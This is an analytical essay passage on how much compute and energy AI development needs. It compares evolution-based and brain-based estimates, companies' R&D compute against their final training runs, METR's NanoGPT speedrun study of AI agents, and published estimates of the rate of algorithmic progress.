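Steven Byrnes, who made the gaming-PC estimate, thinks evolution's total compute is the wrong guide to what engineers will need. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the source code of a learning program. Running the code on data corresponds to childhood, and the trained model corresponds to the adult. Evolution corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code.

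He argues that automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, because it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture what every sort of truck looks like. But one run of a learning algorithm can occupy a large cluster for weeks, and the principles behind it are fairly simple. AlphaStar's learning algorithm combined many components, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps the values of some settings.

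An evolutionary search could also be slow, since a single trial might last months if each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch. Byrnes expects a search that slow to yield only dozens of bits of information, enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent an algorithm. Programmers would instead look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and test it in a small experiment, none of which evolution can do.

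GPT-3 is a partial counterexample, because it can pick up a pattern from examples in its input, and nobody programmed that ability. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that this kind of learning is enough for AGI. Cotra's case for long horizons depends on the possibility that this kind of learning, or something like it, could be enough. Even so, GPT-3 acquired the ability as a by-product of an ordinary training run.

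Byrnes's argument about 10⁴¹ is convincing, but engineers still have to test their ideas. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he guesses that people who had worked out how the brain learns might need only one or two full-length training runs, plus a great many smaller studies. He believes GPT-3 had only one full run, with its settings extrapolated from smaller models. He doesn't estimate how much compute the smaller studies would take.

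### What three companies spent

Company accounts give a rough idea of the split. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on R&D compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
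| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To get the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training FLOP and converted them into dollars:

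cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and that a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A run costs nearly five times as much at the lowest utilisation and highest price as at the highest utilisation and lowest price. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, but their main text and appendix give different ranges. They matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, since companies pay for the work before the release.

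The MiniMax figure is the least certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts its experiments in the total.

The OpenAI estimate relies on investor documents that journalists had seen, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion in all. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the cost of the final runs. Its training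 probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even with every input at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, about a quarter of the $5 billion total.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. During experiments, chips often sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next job, whereas engineers try hard to keep them busy during a final run. If OpenAI's final runs used its chips twice as efficiently as the rest of its R&D did, they accounted for about 17.5% of the FLOP but only 9.6% of the spending.

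Anthropic shows signs of a similar pattern. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. By Denain and Wu's formula, a run of that size would cost $120 million to $560 million, or 2% to 9% of the $5.93 billion. The comparison is loose because Anthropic trained several models, some may have been much larger, and "internal use" includes its staff's everyday use of Claude. Better figures may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public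 should be able to track.

The three companies in the table spent between 4 and 10 times as much on all R&D compute as on their final runs. Including earlier years would add little, because spending has grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate all the earlier years together come to a third of the latest one. Other laboratories' experiments also contributed, and including them might multiply the total by another ten. That would still be far below 10¹⁷ times the cost of a run. However, these companies were improving a method that already worked. Finding a very different one could take much longer, and no company's accounts show what that would cost.

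### What can a follower skip?

If everything outside the final runs was exploration, a company that already knew the results could have trained OpenAI's 2024 models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. Followers can find out what works by reading papers, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or training their own model on its output (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also saves effort.

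Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the comparison covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

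The share of compute that goes to final runs may be a poor test, because a follower that skips the leader's failed experiments can spend the money on its own experiments, leaving the share unchanged. Comparing what each company spent to reach the same level of performance would be better, but nobody has published such a comparison. A follower also can't skip everything outside the final run. For example, it still needs training data, and generating synthetic data counts as R&D compute.

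Anthropic acts as if knowing the method is very valuable. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap. But he also called them commercially sensitive, and companies guard many secrets that would help a rival only a little, so the redactions don't establish how valuable the method is.

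### What does a 1% gain cost?

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a more direct measurement of the compute needed to find improvements, though on a tiny scale. Entrants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

In July 2026, METR used the contest to compare people with AI agents. It first estimated how much human work each gain had taken. Two leading contributors described six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. After correcting these estimates, which tended to be too low, METR settled on about 16 hours for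 each 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Most of that time went on ideas that failed. One contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and the one that worked cut the training time by 3.1%. Another record took about 20 hours of exploring before its author had a hypothesis worth testing, and then only a few hours of tuning. These are small examples of the outer loop, and they support the view that insights themselves come from many evaluations.

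The first 18 or so records, which mostly used techniques borrowed from elsewhere, cost about $200 for each 1% improvement, less than a tenth of the later price. When METR sorted the records by where the idea came from, borrowed improvements took about two hours of work for each 1%, and original ones took about eight times as long. These comparisons rely on the language model's estimates, which matched the contributors' own memories poorly, and the first improvements to any program tend to be the easiest. Still, we would expect a roughly tenfold saving if followers can skip most of the search.

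METR then gave six AI models the contest's 78th record and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. This budget covered the cost of running the model and the chips for its experiments. METR defined a model's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the model and human contributors achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, human contributors achieve more for the same money.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up in a second test. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, sped up the program by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the program, most of them small changes to settings. It also found a better way to load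 the training data, which the maintainer thought was the best idea of the batch.

The exact horizons are unreliable because they depend on the assumed cost of human progress. If human contributors need $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also left computing costs out of the human figure, while experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' spending. But on any of these assumptions, the agents contributed very little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the 82 records. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use AI, and stronger models have been released since.

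### Do the experiments have to be large?

The two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. By contrast, according to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its entire staff in 2025, and Z.ai spent about two and a half times as much. This spending suggests that a few small runs can't settle every question.

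Some results carry over from small models to large ones. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was invented for the NanoGPT contest, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. But METR notes that finding out how well some pretraining methods work on a frontier model may take millions of dollars of compute.

A company can't run many experiments near full size. In 2024, OpenAI's other R&D compute cost about nine times as much as its final runs. That money would pay for nine more sets of runs at full size, 90 at a tenth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. A sensible programme therefore screens most ideas on small models and saves large tests for the few that look promising, much as Meta did when it chose the text for Llama 3.

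The history of the field suggests that the need for large experiments doesn't severely limit progress. The biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer experiments near the size of the biggest run are possible now than ten years ago. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and there is no clear sign that it has. One reply is that the leading companies' budgets have grown along with their runs, so each company may still do as many large experiments as before. If most of the useful experiments happen at a few companies, the total across the field could fall without much effect on progress.

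What counts as "large" also changes over time. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so a run that was at the frontier in 2023 had become small enough to run as an experiment.

If small experiments are enough, a group with a few hundred chips could find a much better method, and a large budget would mainly buy a bigger final training run. If ideas need testing near full size, only the richest companies can search for better methods, and a follower who gets their results saves far more. The evidence suggests something in between, where researchers get most of their ideas from small tests and use larger ones to decide which to trust. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about very fast AI progress, projects that the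 leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, even once AI does much of the research.

The answer also affects how much automated researchers could speed up AI research. A thousand of them could propose ideas much faster than people do, but if testing each idea took a month on a large cluster, most would wait in a queue. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't tell how large the company's experiments need to be.

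## Could one algorithmic insight remove most of the cost?

Most improvements to AI training are small, like the records in the NanoGPT contest. Steven Byrnes expects that one discovery will eventually matter more than all of them. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²², a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

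### What would the missing method be?

Byrnes bases his argument on the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he regards it as one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any redesign of the brain. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. He thinks companies make up for its absence with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

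Developers wouldn't have to prepare a machine with this core for each new field. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and a person who wants to work in industrial design can learn how. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot gets much better within hours. Byrnes says AGI could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. He thought the systems of 2025 were nowhere near this. Ethan Mollick later gave Fable 5.2 a much easier version of the same test, with a target of $20,000 a year.

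The difference Byrnes stresses most is that language models learn by imitation. A model that sees a phrase in some context during training becomes more likely to write it in that context, whereas a person who hears something puzzling is more likely to ask what it means. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. A language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar. Byrnes thinks imitation makes a model useful quickly but stops helping near the limit of what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at chess, but could then continue past that limit.

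Much of this depends on language models never reaching AGI, whatever companies add to them, which *Foom & Doom 1* asserts without argument. Byrnes wrote in mid-2025 that people would find out quite soon whether that was true. Since then the models have kept improving, partly through practice on scored tasks, which depends less on imitation. The cortex is good evidence that a better learner can exist, but much weaker evidence that people can find one, because a short program can be very hard to discover.

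### How little compute, and how much work?

Byrnes's training figure follows fairly naturally from his estimate of the brain's computing speed. He considered 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a conservative upper limit, and a billion seconds of learning at that speed takes 10²³ FLOP, five times his training figure.

His statements about hardware don't quite agree. An RTX 4090 running at its peak speed would need more than seven years to do 2 × 10²² FLOP, but he says one card might take "many months", which implies something closer to 2 × 10²¹. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. These estimates differ by only about tenfold, which is small compared with other disagreements in this subject.

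Learning in two weeks what takes a person decades requires a large speed-up. Byrnes expects it to come from faster hardware, many copies gaining experience in parallel, and less wasted time than people have. That could work for reading, programming and games, but not for skills that require waiting for something slow to happen.

He also expects the method to need little further research once it does something impressive that language models can't. He guesses that it would then take 0 to 30 person-years of work to build a system far better than people at nearly everything, compared with millions in the AI 2027 scenario. But he thinks the first impressive result will be hard to reach, and that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem. His compute figure covers only the inner loop and excludes all of this research.

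### Would the first version be cheap?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that people would first have a crude version of a new method, perhaps combined with a language model, and would make it work by using a great deal of compute. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have used a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. His example is a method that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime. On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used.

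Their exchange turned on a few points:

- **Simplicity.** Greenblatt said that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, and still took many years of research. He thinks the brain is considerably more complicated. Byrnes replied that people easily overstate the brain's complexity. He also thinks that once researchers understand the outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details.
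- **Imitation.** Greenblatt would give a brain-like system 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation learning on the best human data, so that early versions were useful sooner. Byrnes asked him to imagine a woman with a reflex that made her repeat whatever she heard people say, and doubted that it would help her understand anything. Greenblatt answered that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that human data could help whatever one calls the process.
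- **Go.** Byrnes pointed out that AlphaZero needed little extra work to get from skilled play to superhuman play. Greenblatt estimated from the published training curve of AlphaGo Zero that this step would take 30 to 300 times more compute, and noted that Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range.

Byrnes then compared language models to the older Go programs, and his expected new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies that language models will take over a lot of human work first, and that the method that beats them will need vast computing resources.

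Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help straight away. If the brain's algorithm consists of, say, twenty innovations, each should have been useful when it appeared, so AI researchers should get partial benefits too. Byrnes replied that a partial version could help an animal without doing anything a language model can't already do. A third commenter compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Its inventors built many cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may get nothing from it until the last part is in place.

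Byrnes's answer is coherent, but it makes his view very hard to test. If a method looks irrelevant until it is nearly finished, there is no early evidence that it exists. Greenblatt has the better argument about the first human-level AI, because new methods usually start out inefficient and the people most able to try them at scale already have large clusters. Byrnes could still be right about how little compute a human-level AI will need some years later.

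### Why has nobody found it?

Somebody should perhaps have found such a valuable method by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize, whose proof might turn out to be short.

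A probably better reason, from a commenter, is that finding the insight takes many trials, so it had to wait for cheap compute. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one human lifetime by his estimate, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. A hundred such runs would have cost $20 million in 2025, which few people would spend on an unproven idea, but would cost only $3 million in 2030.

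Some evidence supports the other side. Another commenter listed several alternatives to the design that language models now use, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which roughly match it but don't clearly beat it, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. But developers train all of these networks in much the same way on much the same text, so the comparison can't show what a different way of learning would do.

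Scott Alexander tried to estimate how long the wait might be in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last when all one knows is how long it has lasted already. After a years, the chance that it lasts at least another t is

a / (a + t)

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, appeared nine years earlier, in 2017. The rule therefore gives a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He thinks the next discovery may come sooner than the rule suggests, because there are far more researchers than before. The rule is so simple that its result depends almost entirely on which discoveries one counts, and it doesn't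 predict whether the next one will be enough for AGI.

Alexander also expects a new method to need large clusters. Past discoveries became useful when an older method stopped turning extra compute into better results, and they let progress continue. If language models ever stop improving, he predicts a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, after which scaling will resume. He and Byrnes both take the possibility of a new method seriously, but they disagree about whether it would make the large clusters unnecessary or let their owners put them to better use.

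### What did the biggest idea so far do?

The history of language models is a partial test of this. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

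Researchers took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The largest saving came from changing where the network rescales the numbers passing through it, which cut compute by a factor of 1.87. A better way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and most other changes saved less.

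The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four of the changes would give a saving of 3.55 times, but together they saved only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues offer the analogy of a modern car with a Model T engine. It might run worse than a Model T, so testing the engine this way would overestimate how much of the car's progress came from engines.

The researchers also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for text before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can relate each token directly to earlier ones. At small scale, moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the later improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding rough estimates of the gains from mixtures of experts, better data and better ways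 of splitting text into tokens raises this to about 76, still far below 22,000.

Most of the missing factor appeared when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the savings were:

- from the LSTM to an early Transformer: 352
- from a better balance between parameters and data: 3.7
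- from everything else they counted: 2.6

The product is about 3,400. The second item, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, corrects a mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law that had led developers to make models too large for the amount of training text.

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a total factor of 6,930, which a later revision lowered to 3,360. In both versions, inventions whose benefit grows with scale explain nearly 90% of the total, measured logarithmically. The revised figure leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

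The general pattern is more certain than any of the totals, which depend on a long extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest Transformer tested took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, tens of thousands of times less than the models at the far end of the extrapolation. If the gap between the two designs' scaling exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years working out how to scale Transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than this comparison suggests.

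### How one idea can look like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues' formulas show how this happens. They give each design's excess loss, the part that a perfect predictor would avoid, after training with C FLOP:

early Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

With 10¹⁸ FLOP, the Transformer's excess loss is about 1.9. An LSTM would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to do as well, so the Transformer is about 60 times as efficient. The same calculation at other scales gives:

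| Transformer's compute | Excess loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.8 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.9 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 60 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 0.8 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Every row uses the same design. The compute used for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and at that rate it takes six and a half years to go from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Someone who compared each year's model with an LSTM would see algorithms improving by nearly 60% a year, although nobody had invented anything since the Transformer, but would see no improvement if they compared it with an earlier Transformer.

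Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the size of this effect using an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the measured gain was 21,400-fold for developers whose training runs grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for those whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

Forethought thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the role of scale. They assumed that a mixture of experts reduces compute by a factor of two at every scale, but one later study estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and another a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates of the saving differ, but both studies found that it grows with compute.

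### How fast are algorithms improving?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 30% a year to 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things. *Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, is about the price of using models. The last figure in the table comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI.

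| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | Compute needed for a given performance, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | The same, rebuilt from tests of individual inventions |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | About 4 times | Everything that makes training more efficient at a leading company |
| *Price of Progress* | About 3 times | Price of running a model of fixed quality, leaving out cheaper hardware |
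| Byrnes | About 1.3 times | The core learning algorithm since 2018, leaving out the Transformer itself |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Catching up with what an earlier model could do |

Byrnes's figure comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he wrote after asking Greenblatt what the progress consisted of. He allows a factor of two or three for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller inventions that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and about two for tricks they left out. Together, these factors make a roughly tenfold gain since 2018. He doesn't count the inventions that let models handle long texts, which he thinks are important but couldn't quantify. He also leaves out changes that give models new abilities, such as training them to reason at length before answering.

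He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of peak speed it achieves from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get back to 60%. Calling this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms counts the gain twice if the new chips were already counted at full value. Such savings are also limited, since no chip can run faster than its peak speed.

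Fourfold progress each year for seven years would compound to a factor of about 16,000. Byrnes finds even a factor of 3,000 unbelievable for the period in which Amodei has worked on Transformers. But he admits that he has no experience training language models, and companies keep many of their methods secret, so his estimate is best treated as a count of what is publicly known.

Two of the rates do not measure how quickly the leading developers' own requirements are falling. One is the fall in the price of using a model, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation from steadily better large models. The other, MIRI's, describes followers, who can skip much of the original search.

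Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that earlier research mostly did not account for better data or inventions whose benefit grows with scale.

The choice of rate has a large effect on forecasts. The 2030 training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be equivalent to 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms if efficiency tripled each year, but only 3 × 10³⁰ if it grew 30% a year, which is less than the lowest of Cotra's three neural network medians. Her assumption of 30% a year may have been roughly right for learning algorithms in the narrow sense. But data and training after pretraining have improved too, and a forecast of what AI can do has to include them.

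### Why did GPT-2 become 600 times cheaper to match?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* checks its estimate against one well-documented case. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Seven years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using a program called nanochat that takes three hours on eight H100s. The cost had halved about every nine months, close to the rate that Ho and colleagues found.

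Byrnes suggests that the factor of 600 might break down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Programs that use the chips better | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

On this account, the learning algorithm improved by only about 26% a year. He guessed the breakdown, choosing factors that multiply to 600, and says he didn't check it in detail. It shows that his view is compatible with the fall in cost, but other breakdowns would fit as well.

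Better text plausibly explains a large part of the saving. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat learned from educational pages that its developers had selected with far more care. That should help a great deal on a test of knowledge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from changing the model with the gains from changing the data. The model changes went from GPT-2's design to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model. The data changes went from a copy of GPT-2's training text to modern collections that use trained classifiers to choose pages. The data accounted for more of the improvement, but Patel and Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that work on the models was much less important.

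The history of GPT-2 also fits Greenblatt's expectation about new methods. Matching GPT-2 took a well-funded laboratory in 2019 and now costs less than a tank of petrol. If a brain-like method followed the same path, the first version would need a large budget, and a version that needs only Byrnes's single graphics card would come years later.

### Does a better idea replace compute?

For a fixed target, such as matching GPT-2, an invention that doubles efficiency halves the number of chips needed, so a developer can pay for either research or hardware. Most of the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested work like this, because they save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

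The Transformer saved compute at every scale tested, and it also made additional compute more useful. By the formulas above, multiplying compute by 100 with Transformers brought the same gain as multiplying it by about 450 with LSTMs. The companies with the most chips therefore benefited most from the idea. Other ideas help less as compute grows. According to research cited by Forethought, filtering out poor training text helps small runs, but with enough compute it's better to filter nothing.

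Compute also helps people notice good ideas. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the Transformer's 14-fold advantage was large enough to see, but an invention with a small benefit at that scale could easily lose to an older design that researchers have spent years tuning. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, and somebody would soon notice. Byrnes suggests that the mistake about balancing parameters and data similarly survived until 2022 because it did little harm in small runs and took many very large ones to detect.

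Gundlach and colleagues' results support part of the insight view, since a single invention accounts for most of the progress they could explain, but they give much less support to the idea that the next one will work on a gaming PC. Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without reaching human level, so a method that reached it with 2 × 10²² FLOP would have to be at least 25,000 times as efficient. At that scale, the Transformer is about 1,600 times as efficient as the LSTM, according to the formulas. Byrnes's method would have to be a far bigger advance than the biggest on record and show its full benefit in a tiny training run.

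Byrnes would answer that such comparisons don't apply to a different kind of learner. He draws the opposite lesson from the same history. If the field found one good design and then improved it only about tenfold, researchers evidently approach a method's limit quite fast, and should do so again after the next breakthrough. He adds that language models kept improving for a long time because they depend on data and compute, which a brain-like method wouldn't. This assumes that a brain-like method would need little of either, which is the point in dispute. The only real evidence for such a learner is the brain, and the estimate of how little it would need depends on his reading of how the brain works.

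Even if Byrnes is right, large clusters would still be useful. He expects a brain-like AI to improve with more neurons, more speed and many copies sharing what they learn, all of which take compute. The insight would greatly reduce what it takes to reach human level, and the owners of the largest clusters could use it to go well beyond that level.

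## How much energy would it take?

Whatever the brain's method of learning is, it runs on about 20 watts. Over the billion seconds that Cotra allowed for growing up, that comes to:

20 W × 10⁹ seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ joules ≈ 5,600 kWh

An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so it uses the same amount in a little over six months.

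For the machine, take Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 40% of its peak, and draws 1.4 kW including its share of the cooling:

- chip time: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 350 million hours
- energy: 350 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 490 million kWh, or 490 GWh

That is nearly 90,000 times as much as the brain.

Epoch AI puts the real run at 310 GWh, or about 56,000 times as much. Its estimate starts from 246 million chip-hours and gives each chip an average power of:

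0.7 kW × 2.03 (other hardware) × 1.2 (cooling and power conversion) × 0.75 (average draw relative to peak) ≈ 1.28 kW

This is 9% below the 1.4 kW assumed above, so most of the gap comes from the chip-hours. Finishing in 246 million chip-hours would require each chip to sustain 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 56% of its peak, which is above the usual range. xAI may have run its chips unusually efficiently, or done some of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which the chips handle faster. But both the FLOP and the chip-hours are estimates based on the company's vague public statements, and one of them may be wrong.

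The factor of 56,000 is the product of two ratios. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computing as Cotra's lifetime figure, and its chips used about 110 times as much energy per FLOP as a brain does on Carlsmith's central estimate. The size of each ratio's contribution depends on that estimate. If the brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, chips are already about as efficient as brains, and nearly all the gap comes from the amount of computing used in training. If it does 10¹⁷, the top of the range, most of the gap comes from the chips' lower efficiency.

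### What the ratio leaves out

In some ways the ratio makes the machine look worse than it is. All the copies of a model share one training run, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. A child also needs a body, food, a home and teachers. From the national totals that Epoch AI uses, an average American accounts for about 81,000 kWh a year from all fuels, or 2.6 GWh over 32 years. On that basis, Grok 4's training took as much energy as about 120 Americans growing up. (This slightly favours the machine, because a gas-fired power station burns around two units of fuel energy for each unit of electricity.)

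The brain also starts with the results of evolution, which Cotra estimates took 10⁴¹ FLOP. If earlier animals' nervous systems were as energy-efficient as Carlsmith's central estimate implies ours are, that computation would have taken 2 × 10²⁷ joules, nearly two trillion times the energy used to train Grok 4.

Other omissions make the machine look more efficient than it is. The 310 GWh covers only Grok 4's final training run. If final runs took the same share of xAI's R&D compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, and energy use was proportional to spending, developing Grok 4 took roughly 1,400 to 3,200 GWh in all.

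The ratio also leaves out inference. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A billion people each sending ten such messages a week would use 310 GWh a year. Many requests use much more energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled AI use at an Australian university. The most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity, and multiplying a typical figure by the number of messages gave less than a third of the total. This is partly because one message to an agent can trigger many calls to the model. The result depends on an assumed mix of tasks, but companies are moving towards heavier uses.

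In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. For a popular model, inference could easily use more energy than the final training run.

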